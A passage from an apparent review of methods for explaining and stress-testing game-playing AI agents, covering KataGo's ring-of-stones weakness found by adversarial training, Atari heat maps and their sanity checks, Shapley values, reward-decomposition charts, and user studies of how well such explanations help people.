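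Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network on pairs of almost identical positions, one with the ring complete and one with it broken. At layer 26 of about 40, a few groups of numbers changed sharply across the whole board. The same groups differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions. These groups showed no unusual change when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. This is good evidence that the numbers respond to rings, but the researchers did not alter them to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. They also caution that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

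Wu suggests that the weakness arises because the network passes information about liberties from stone to neighbouring stone. When the stones form a ring, the information travels around it, and the network does not detect that it has returned to its starting point. The network therefore counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion, Wu estimates that such a method would give the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would be unlikely to replace it. He is over 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

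### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began using ring positions he had picked by hand to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent. By May 2023 an updated KataGo that used search beat the original adversary in all 400 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations.

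Tseng and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. In KataGo's usual type of network, information mostly spreads between neighbouring points. The table shows how often a newly trained ring adversary beat each network.

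| Network | At 4,096 simulations per move | At 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder, and each repaired version of KataGo beat the adversaries it had trained against nearly every time. But adversaries could beat it again by slightly changing the ring. These variants look alike to a person, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. The network seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

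The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, since a network that relates distant points directly made the same mistake. His point that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about them is unaffected. Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a mixture of the two network types substantially reduced the attack's average success rate from 70.44 per cent, but Tseng and colleagues note that this design is still vulnerable.

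They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. An adversary could get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations, but did much worse when KataGo searched further. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results may not apply to the version that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026.

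### Typical decisions and rare failures

The managers or officials who approve a system usually see explanations of ordinary decisions. Suppose one Go position in 1,000 contains a dangerous ring. A reviewer who examined KataGo's display for 100 random positions would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The display for that position would show a comfortable lead, so the reviewer would have to know enough about Go, and doubt the program enough, to disagree with it.

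Many strong players had studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. The adversary found the weakness because its training rewarded it for beating KataGo. It could then create a position in almost every game that hardly ever arises by chance.

Testing with a trained opponent exaggerates how often a system would fail in a hospital or at a junction, because patients and traffic do not try to defeat the systems that make decisions about them. But a hospital's system will still meet unusual cases over many thousands of decisions, and a deliberate search can find some of its failures before they affect a patient. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method that is faster than training an opponent and looks directly for situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, whatever the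 agent's design.

A search for weaknesses that finds none is reassuring only if the search was strong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares ways of provoking illegal moves from models that generate moves in a board game. The method that steered the model directly towards an illegal move was always the most effective, usually by a wide margin. Another method did about as well as playing at random, so a tester who used only that method could have approved a faulty model.

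An approver should also ask whether the testers trained a new attack after the latest repair. In May 2023 KataGo's developers could truthfully have reported that the known adversary no longer won any games against KataGo with search. Looking thoroughly for new attacks takes a lot of computation, however. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

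## Atari agents: heat maps of what the network attends to

KataGo's display gives one win rate for a whole position without showing which stones it depends on. Heat maps are meant to show this kind of dependence. In reinforcement learning, researchers have developed them largely on agents that play Atari 2600 games, which are home video games from the late 1970s and 1980s. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent receives the screen image and chooses a joystick movement. It does not search ahead, so it has no visit counts or expected line of play to display.

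### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made heat maps for agents with a single network that produces both a policy and a value. The network receives each screen as a grey picture of 80 by 80 pixels. To map one moment of a game, the researchers took these steps:

1. They ran the network on the real screen and recorded its output.
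2. They blurred one small round patch, left the rest sharp, and ran the network again.
3. They gave the patch a score for how far the output had moved.
4. They repeated this for patches centred on every fifth pixel across and down, 256 in all.
5. They laid the scores over the screen as colour, blue for the policy and red for the value.

The altered screen is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original screen, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask with values close to 1 at the centre of the patch and close to 0 far from it. The patch's score for the policy is

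S = ½ × Σ (z_a(I) − z_a(I′))²

Here z_a is the raw number the network outputs for action a before converting these numbers into probabilities, and the sum runs over all actions. The score for the value is half the squared change in the value estimate.

In an invented example, the network gives 2.0 to moving left, 0.5 to staying put and 1.0 to moving right. Blurring the ball changes these numbers to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.8. The patch's score is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (1.00 + 0 + 0.64), or 0.82. Blurring a corner of the wall changes only the last number, from 1.0 to 1.1, and scores 0.005. The map therefore shows a bright ball and a dark corner. The researchers chose blurring because it only makes the ball's position less certain, whereas a plain grey square would add edges that the network might respond to.

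The score measures how much the network's output changes when a region of the image is blurred. People often describe the bright regions, where the score is high, as what the agent "attends to", but the score does not show what the network works out from a region. It also does not show which action the region favours, because the changes are squared.

The maps changed the researchers' minds about some agents. Their agent for Pong, a simple table-tennis game, beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But before the shot, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including at the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that works because this opponent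 is completely predictable. That is plausible, but the agent has a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. The agent could therefore still have used the ball's earlier positions, even though the map was dark at the ball.

### An agent trained with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the heat maps on a case where they knew the right answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would choose, then trained one agent to copy the strong agent's moves with these hints on the screen. They trained a control agent the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as typical human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. With the heat maps, they could clearly tell the two apart in all three games tested.

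Thirty-one students at Oregon State University then watched videos of the two agents playing Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them. After each pair of videos they answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
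| Agent trained with hints | 15 students (48.4%) | 8 students (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 students (16.1%) | 5 students (16.1%) |

The students also said what information they thought each agent mainly used. Without the maps, 67.7 per cent said the agent trained with hints used the ball, but with the maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

The maps seem to have helped, although 13 of the 31 students still chose the wrong agent or could not decide. All 31 saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so a second viewing may account for some of the change. The flaw was also unusually easy to see on a map, because the bright patch lay over dots that have no role in Breakout. If an agent responded to the ball in the wrong way, its map could look just like a sound agent's.

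### Claims tested by changing the game

Researchers have drawn much bolder conclusions from heat maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about agents and cited heat maps as evidence for them. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

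Atrey and colleagues checked three explanations with Toybox, a set of Atari games whose state researchers can change. Blurring a patch of the screen produces an image that the game would never display, so the network's response to it may mean little. Moving the bricks within the game produces a normal screen.

The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, but experiments did not support it. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and score quickly. Heat maps can be bright at the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues found that the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The tunnel became dimmer when they shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. The pattern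 also changed when they mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle together.

A second check used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often marked the score displayed on the screen as brightly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down, replaced it with random numbers, or reset it to zero every few steps. The agent then collected less reward, by varying amounts, usually because it died early. The map had therefore highlighted something that affected the agent's play. But the score stayed about as bright under every change, and differences in brightness correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so someone watching the map could not have told that the agent was about to fail.

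The third explanation failed even a simple check. Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them, but over 1,000 frames the researchers found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference either.

In the tests of the tunnel and the enemies, Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness of the map, not whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel or escaped the moved enemies. The results show that the maps do not support these explanations, but the explanations could still be partly true. For example, an agent that always digs on one side might have learned to aim at tunnels only there.

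Atrey and colleagues agree with defenders of heat maps that a map is a good source of ideas to test. Greydanus and colleagues used one to study a weak agent for Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player must avoid ghosts. The map did not highlight the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. This probably explains why the agent failed to avoid ghosts, and anyone can check the reward without relying on the map. Managers and officials can rarely run such a test themselves, but they can ask the developer for the result.

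### Maps of networks with random weights

Some heat maps look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using networks that classify pictures. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but cannot use to classify new pictures. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

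One method, guided backpropagation, traces the output back through the network to the pixels and discards negative contributions on the way. Its map did not change even after the researchers had randomised every layer. The plain gradient, a simpler method that measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, but a viewer could still make out the bird. The method multiplies the network's response by the pixels themselves, so shapes from the photograph remain visible. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained network, produces strikingly similar images. A viewer would expect a good explanation to look like a neat outline of the bird.

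Later results were more favorable to some of the methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

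Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight test on five methods that alter the screen, using 1,000 screens from each of four Atari games. Most of the methods passed, but the heat maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

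They attribute this to the formula, which counts changes in the numbers for every action. In the invented Breakout example, suppose blurring a patch lowers the numbers for staying put and moving right by 1 each. The patch scores 1.0, more than the ball, although the agent still moves left and is even more likely to do so than before. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

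A method can pass this test and still mark the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly. They covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels in order of brightness on the map, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method did well in every version of the test. The ranking depended on whether the researchers covered the screen with black or with random noise, and on whether they measured the agent's preference for its action or its estimate of the whole situation. In one version, random maps beat all five methods in two of the games, until the researchers changed some of the methods' settings. A claim that a heat map "passed a faithfulness test" is therefore of little use without details of the test.

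### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Blurring has no agreed rule for dividing credit between regions that work together. Shapley values supply one. They come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who achieved it jointly. In an explanation, the players are features, the separate pieces of information that the system receives. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

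where n is the number of features, v(C) is the output when the system knows only the features in the set C, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. In words, one reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averages this over all possible orders. The values always add up to the full difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Features that make the same difference get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. Together with a rule for combining games, these conditions leave the Shapley value as the only possible division.

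*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies the idea to agents. In its example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. With no information it would turn right half the time, so the sign raises the probability of turning right by 0.5, which is divided between the arrow and the distance. If the car would choose at random without the arrow, the arrow gets all 0.5. If the distance alone would also have made it turn right, each gets 0.25. The two cars behave the same way whenever the whole sign is visible, and their explanations differ only because of what they would do if part of it were missing.

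The calculation requires an assumption about the missing features. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over the situations that the agent meets and that match the known features. Their car passes two junctions, one with a sign showing a right arrow and 10 miles, the other with a sign showing a left arrow and 2 miles. The distance identifies the junction just as well as the arrow does, so it gets a value of 0.25 even if the car follows only the arrows. Another method fills in the missing features independently of the known ones. An unused feature then gets a value of zero, but the calculation includes signs that the car never meets, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent's response to such impossible situations uninterpretable. Their choice is reasonable, but it means that a positive value does not prove that the agent used the information.

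The framework also separates influence on an action from influence on its result. Both roads from the first junction are equally long, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not the length of the journey. A chart of Shapley values for a treatment system could look quite different depending on whether it explains the recommended drug, the patient's expected outcome under the system's policy, or the system's own estimate of that outcome, so a reader would need to know which one it explains.

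Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets to consider. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train additional networks to estimate them. They tested the method on agents that play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a small version with eight features, the mean squared error was below 0.01. In a version with 36 features, the estimates stabilized during training, but nobody can check them directly because an exact calculation would involve about 69 billion sets.

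One of their examples shows how easily people can find a sensible story in such values. An agent had to find a code of four letters, each A, B or C. Its second, third and fourth guesses had the most influence on its next guess, CCCB, while its first guess had a neutral influence. Beechey and Şimşek read this as logical play, since the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs, and they call the first guess redundant. But the later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue from the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC, because it showed that the C was in the right place, so the first guess was not logically redundant. The neutral value may still be correct, perhaps because the agent's later guesses already reflected the first clue. Beechey and Şimşek warn against reading too much into the example and call for user studies of whether such explanations help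 people.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A doctor who sees a score of +0.2 for a measurement might conclude that a higher value would make the system more likely to recommend a drug. The table shows three invented systems that each base their recommendation on a single measurement. The measurement takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and the patient's is 3.

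| Probability of recommending the drug | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| System B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| System C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output for this patient minus the average output. It is 0.2 for all three systems. Yet a slightly higher measurement would make system A more likely to recommend the drug and system B less likely, and would make no difference to system C.

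*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, meet both conditions.

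The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the comparison cases lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near this case with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee to tell one local behaviour from another, such as rising from falling, better than random guessing would.

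A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, but the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the feature had much effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

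The theorem does not cover every method. Blurring scores are not complete, because they do not add up to any fixed total. The version of Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues prefer is not linear in the required sense when features are correlated, as the credit for the unused distance shows. But the theorem still applies to it in the drug example, because all versions of the Shapley value agree when there is only one feature.

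Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered cases to find out. The doctor could enter a measurement of 4 and see what the system recommends. Tseng and colleagues likewise swapped one stone and read the new estimate to show that KataGo-style programs misjudge a ring of stones. Direct testing can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model responds to any of ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

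## Tests on lay people: reward bars and selected clips of play

Heat maps do not show what an agent expects to gain from an action. If the agent in a racing game swerves, it could be heading for the finish or avoiding a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to introduce a chart that distinguishes the two cases. They first designed the chart for experts, and researchers at Oregon State University then tested it on people who had never studied AI. Others have since run similar tests with video clips, diagrams and written explanations.

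### How a value becomes a chart

The chart suits agents that estimate a value for each possible action. This action value is the future reward the agent expects if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest value, but people cannot tell from a single number why that action is better. However, designers often combine several kinds of reward into one. In the video game Dota 2, one reward is the sum of more than ten quantities, including kills and deaths.

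Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the kinds separate during training. The agent learns an estimate Q_c(s, a) for each kind of reward c and chooses by their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, one subtracts the estimates kind by kind:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Each difference becomes a bar on the chart. Bars above zero are reasons for a₁, and bars below zero are reasons against it.

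The table gives invented numbers for a delivery robot that takes a detour instead of crossing a crowded hall.

| Kind of reward | Detour | Hall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Collisions | −3 | −12 | +9 |
| Blocking people's way | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Battery use | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Waiting at doors | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | +6 |

A chart with many bars can overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version. It includes the largest bars in favour of the detour, added one at a time until their sum exceeds the 12 points against it. Collisions alone give only 9, but collisions and blocking together give 16. The shorter version also includes the fewest bars against the detour that show why both reasons are necessary. Late delivery is enough, because its 10 points would outweigh the 9 for collisions. The resulting three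 bars show that the robot takes the detour because fewer collisions and less obstruction outweigh a later delivery.

The bars add up to the numbers that the agent compares when it chooses an action, but they can wrongly forecast what the agent will collect. In one older training method, each estimate is trained as if its kind of reward were the only one that mattered. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained such an agent in a small grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs. It stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The bars showed expected rewards from both gold and treasure after every action except the step up to the treasure, which would end the game. The agent never went to collect the gold, because the estimate for gold was based on a route that the agent as a whole did not follow.

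Their own method updates every estimate on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the best total. They prove that the separate estimates converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world the errors of a simple network trained this way fell almost to zero.

The bars can also show whether an agent pursues what its designers wanted. To help an agent learn a simulated moon landing, its designers gave it small extra rewards for flying slowly and approaching the landing pad. The bars showed that these rewards decided the agent's actions almost entirely, even near the pad, where one would expect the danger of a crash to matter most. An official or manager would want to know this before approving a real vehicle.

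The method requires a reward that divides into meaningful kinds, and the developer has to separate them before training. AlphaGo's only reward is for winning, so its chart would have a single bar.

### A strategy game with 124 participants

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and heat maps on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About 78 per cent had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

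The researchers built a simple game so that everyone would see the same decisions. At each decision, the agent had to attack an object, such as a fort, a tank or a town, in one of the map's four quadrants. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its friends. The agent learned separate estimates for six kinds of reward, so a full display had 24 bars, six for each possible target. Each bar had five heat maps, which showed how much the estimate depended on properties such as an object's health or whether it was a friend.

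The participants fell into four groups. The control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw the heat maps, a third also saw the bars, and a fourth saw both. In a two-hour session, each person went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and said why, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received.

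At the end, every participant described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers sorted the statements in these answers into 18 categories and marked each answer. The agent's four basic principles, such as maximising its score, were worth 25 per cent each. Finer points raised the mark slightly, and mistakes lowered it slightly.

Only the group that saw both heat maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005; if the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such studies). Each group had only about 31 people, so a modest benefit from one kind of explanation alone could easily have gone undetected. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that did not, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heat maps was not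 significant (p = 0.086).

People learned different things from the two displays. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the heat maps.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for harming friends, even for many attacks on enemies, although once trained it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other target. The agent had learned these estimates while it still made random moves to explore the game, so they included penalties for accidents that no longer happened. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn of this problem with the agent's training method. Only eight participants pointed out the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

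Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions overall. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At another, 77 per cent of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank. Most of the few who predicted correctly had seen the bars, which showed that destroying a fort would earn more.

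At three decisions, the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. One person with both displays called it "confusing all around" to work out the main factor. Another tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friend and enemy, and the health of its targets, and answered wrongly. A control participant correctly chose a different target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects".

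The combined display also took a lot of effort to use. At every decision, seeing both displays added more time than the heat maps and the bars had added separately. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The limit was 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the rest, which is longer than a doctor or an operator would usually have. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people can ignore them when a decision is already clear.

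### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions by hand. Someone who has to judge an agent from thousands of hours of operation needs a way to find the moments worth watching. For instance, someone who watches a recording of a self-driving car on an empty motorway learns little about what it does when another car cuts in.

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects such moments automatically. Saulières classes it as a policy summary, because it describes an agent's behaviour as a whole through examples. It gives every state s an importance:

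I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the action values of its best and worst actions. In an invented example from Ms. Pac-Man, the four directions in a quiet corridor might have values of 50, 49, 48 and 47. The importance is then 3, and a mistake would matter little. At a junction with a ghost on one side, the values might be 50, 48, 45 and 5, which gives an importance of 45.

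The program runs the agent through many simulated games and keeps clips of the most important states, with some play before and after each for context. The most important states are often alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important states of other kinds. In the first tests, with 88 participants, people identified the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents more often from these summaries than from random clips. Researchers still use the method as a standard of comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), on summarising agents in text.

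The formula works badly if the agent has hardly ever tried some actions, because the values of those actions may be arbitrarily low. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, met this problem with agents that could make nine joystick movements, some of them nearly interchangeable. They instead used the gap between the best and the second-best action, which favours moments when a single action stands out. The junction with the ghost would now have an importance of only 2, because a second direction is almost as good as the best.

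Both formulas rely on the agent's own estimates, so they can miss dangers the agent has failed to detect. KataGo's estimated win rate stayed high while its ring of stones was under threat. It probably gave many moves nearly the same value, and if so, this kind of summary would have left the position out. Selected clips can show how an agent handles the situations it treats as critical, but they cannot replace a search for failures.

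### Clips with and without heat maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating pellets. One kind of pellet, the power pill, lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. The first agent learned from the ordinary score, the second received a reward only for power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

The researchers recruited people online and put 33 or 34 in each of four groups, according to their 2022 summary of the study. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two watched clips chosen at random. One group in each pair also saw a green heat map over the video. Each agent's summary had five clips, and the researchers hid the score.

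Participants first described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. For example, for the agent trained on power pills, they gained a point for choosing power pills and lost one for choosing cherries. In the second task, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which of the two they would want to play on their behalf. The right choice was the agent with the higher average score, and guessing would succeed half the time.

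| Clips shown | Points for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected, with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without heat maps, people who watched random clips did little better than guessing when they chose between agents. People who watched selected clips did significantly better, both at choosing between agents and at picking the right objects. When both groups also had heat maps, the selected clips still helped people pick the right objects, but the difference in choosing agents was no longer significant.

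Heat maps did not significantly improve results in either task. Among people shown selected clips, those who also saw heat maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.088). Among people shown random clips, those who also saw heat maps earned half as many points for picking objects as those who did not. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, so their analysis does not establish whether the maps did harm.

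Most participants who had heat maps did not mention them when they explained their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". In pilot studies, some people mistook widely spread bright areas for a sign of a good agent, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned which information mattered. People familiar with machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. The result may be partly due to these particular maps, which were hard to follow because they moved with the video, and which were made with a method that responded only weakly to which action the agent had chosen.

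Huber and colleagues draw attention to how researchers choose which single decisions to explain, which is easy to overlook in other experiments. That choice may affect people's understanding more than the explanation does. For example, Anderson and colleagues showed their heat maps with decisions they had picked for variety.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Much of what an approver needs to know about an agent is its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify that goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, another to eat power pills and ghosts, a third to survive, and the fourth to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people recruited online saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision,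 and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar moment during training;
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence describing its next action;
- a heat map of what most influenced its next action.

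Participants rated their confidence after each answer. After each set of four, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
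| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The middle two columns combine the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident". With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31 per cent among "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent among "very confident" ones. With the description of the next action, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21 per cent of the time, below chance. With the heat map, people were confident in nearly half of their answers and did no better on those than if they had guessed.

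People did better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the video. Their accuracy with it ranged from 40.5 per cent for the agent that ate dots to 69.3 per cent for the one that ate power pills and ghosts. People often confused these two, since both agents move around the maze eating things. The chart of expected rewards came second because of one goal, losing a life. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they did so 50.5 per cent of the time. For the other three goals, accuracy with the chart was close to chance.

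The description of the next action seemed to work better for the agent that tried to survive, with 46.5 per cent correct, but part of that success came from a preference for the answer "survive". People chose it 144 times in 400 answers, although it was correct only 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to believe that an agent would try to lose. With the heat map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People apparently assumed that an agent would respond to the same objects as they would if they had its goal.

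The comparison is a hard test for explanations of a single action, because they were not designed to reveal a long-term goal. The study also had no group that saw the game without any explanation, so it cannot show how much the video added to what people could work out for themselves. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, that they asked only four questions per explanation, and that they did not check people's attention during the survey. Their agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which would have made those goals harder to recognise. These weaknesses could have lowered the scores, but they do not explain why people felt so sure of wrong answers.

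### Explanations that improved predictions

Some explanations have helped people predict what an agent will do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested answers to "why" and "why not" questions about an agent playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The answers came from a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what in the game. The graph shows that building supply depots allows the agent to train more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings.

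The researchers drew the arrows by hand. A program then used records of the agent's training to estimate how strongly each quantity affected the next. To answer "why", it followed the arrows from the action to the rewards and reported the first and last links. To answer "why not", it worked out the conditions under which the other action would be best and compared them with the current state of the game. For example, someone might ask why the agent had built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent had one supply depot, but the program calculated that three would be best before building a barracks. It answered that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, with the final goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

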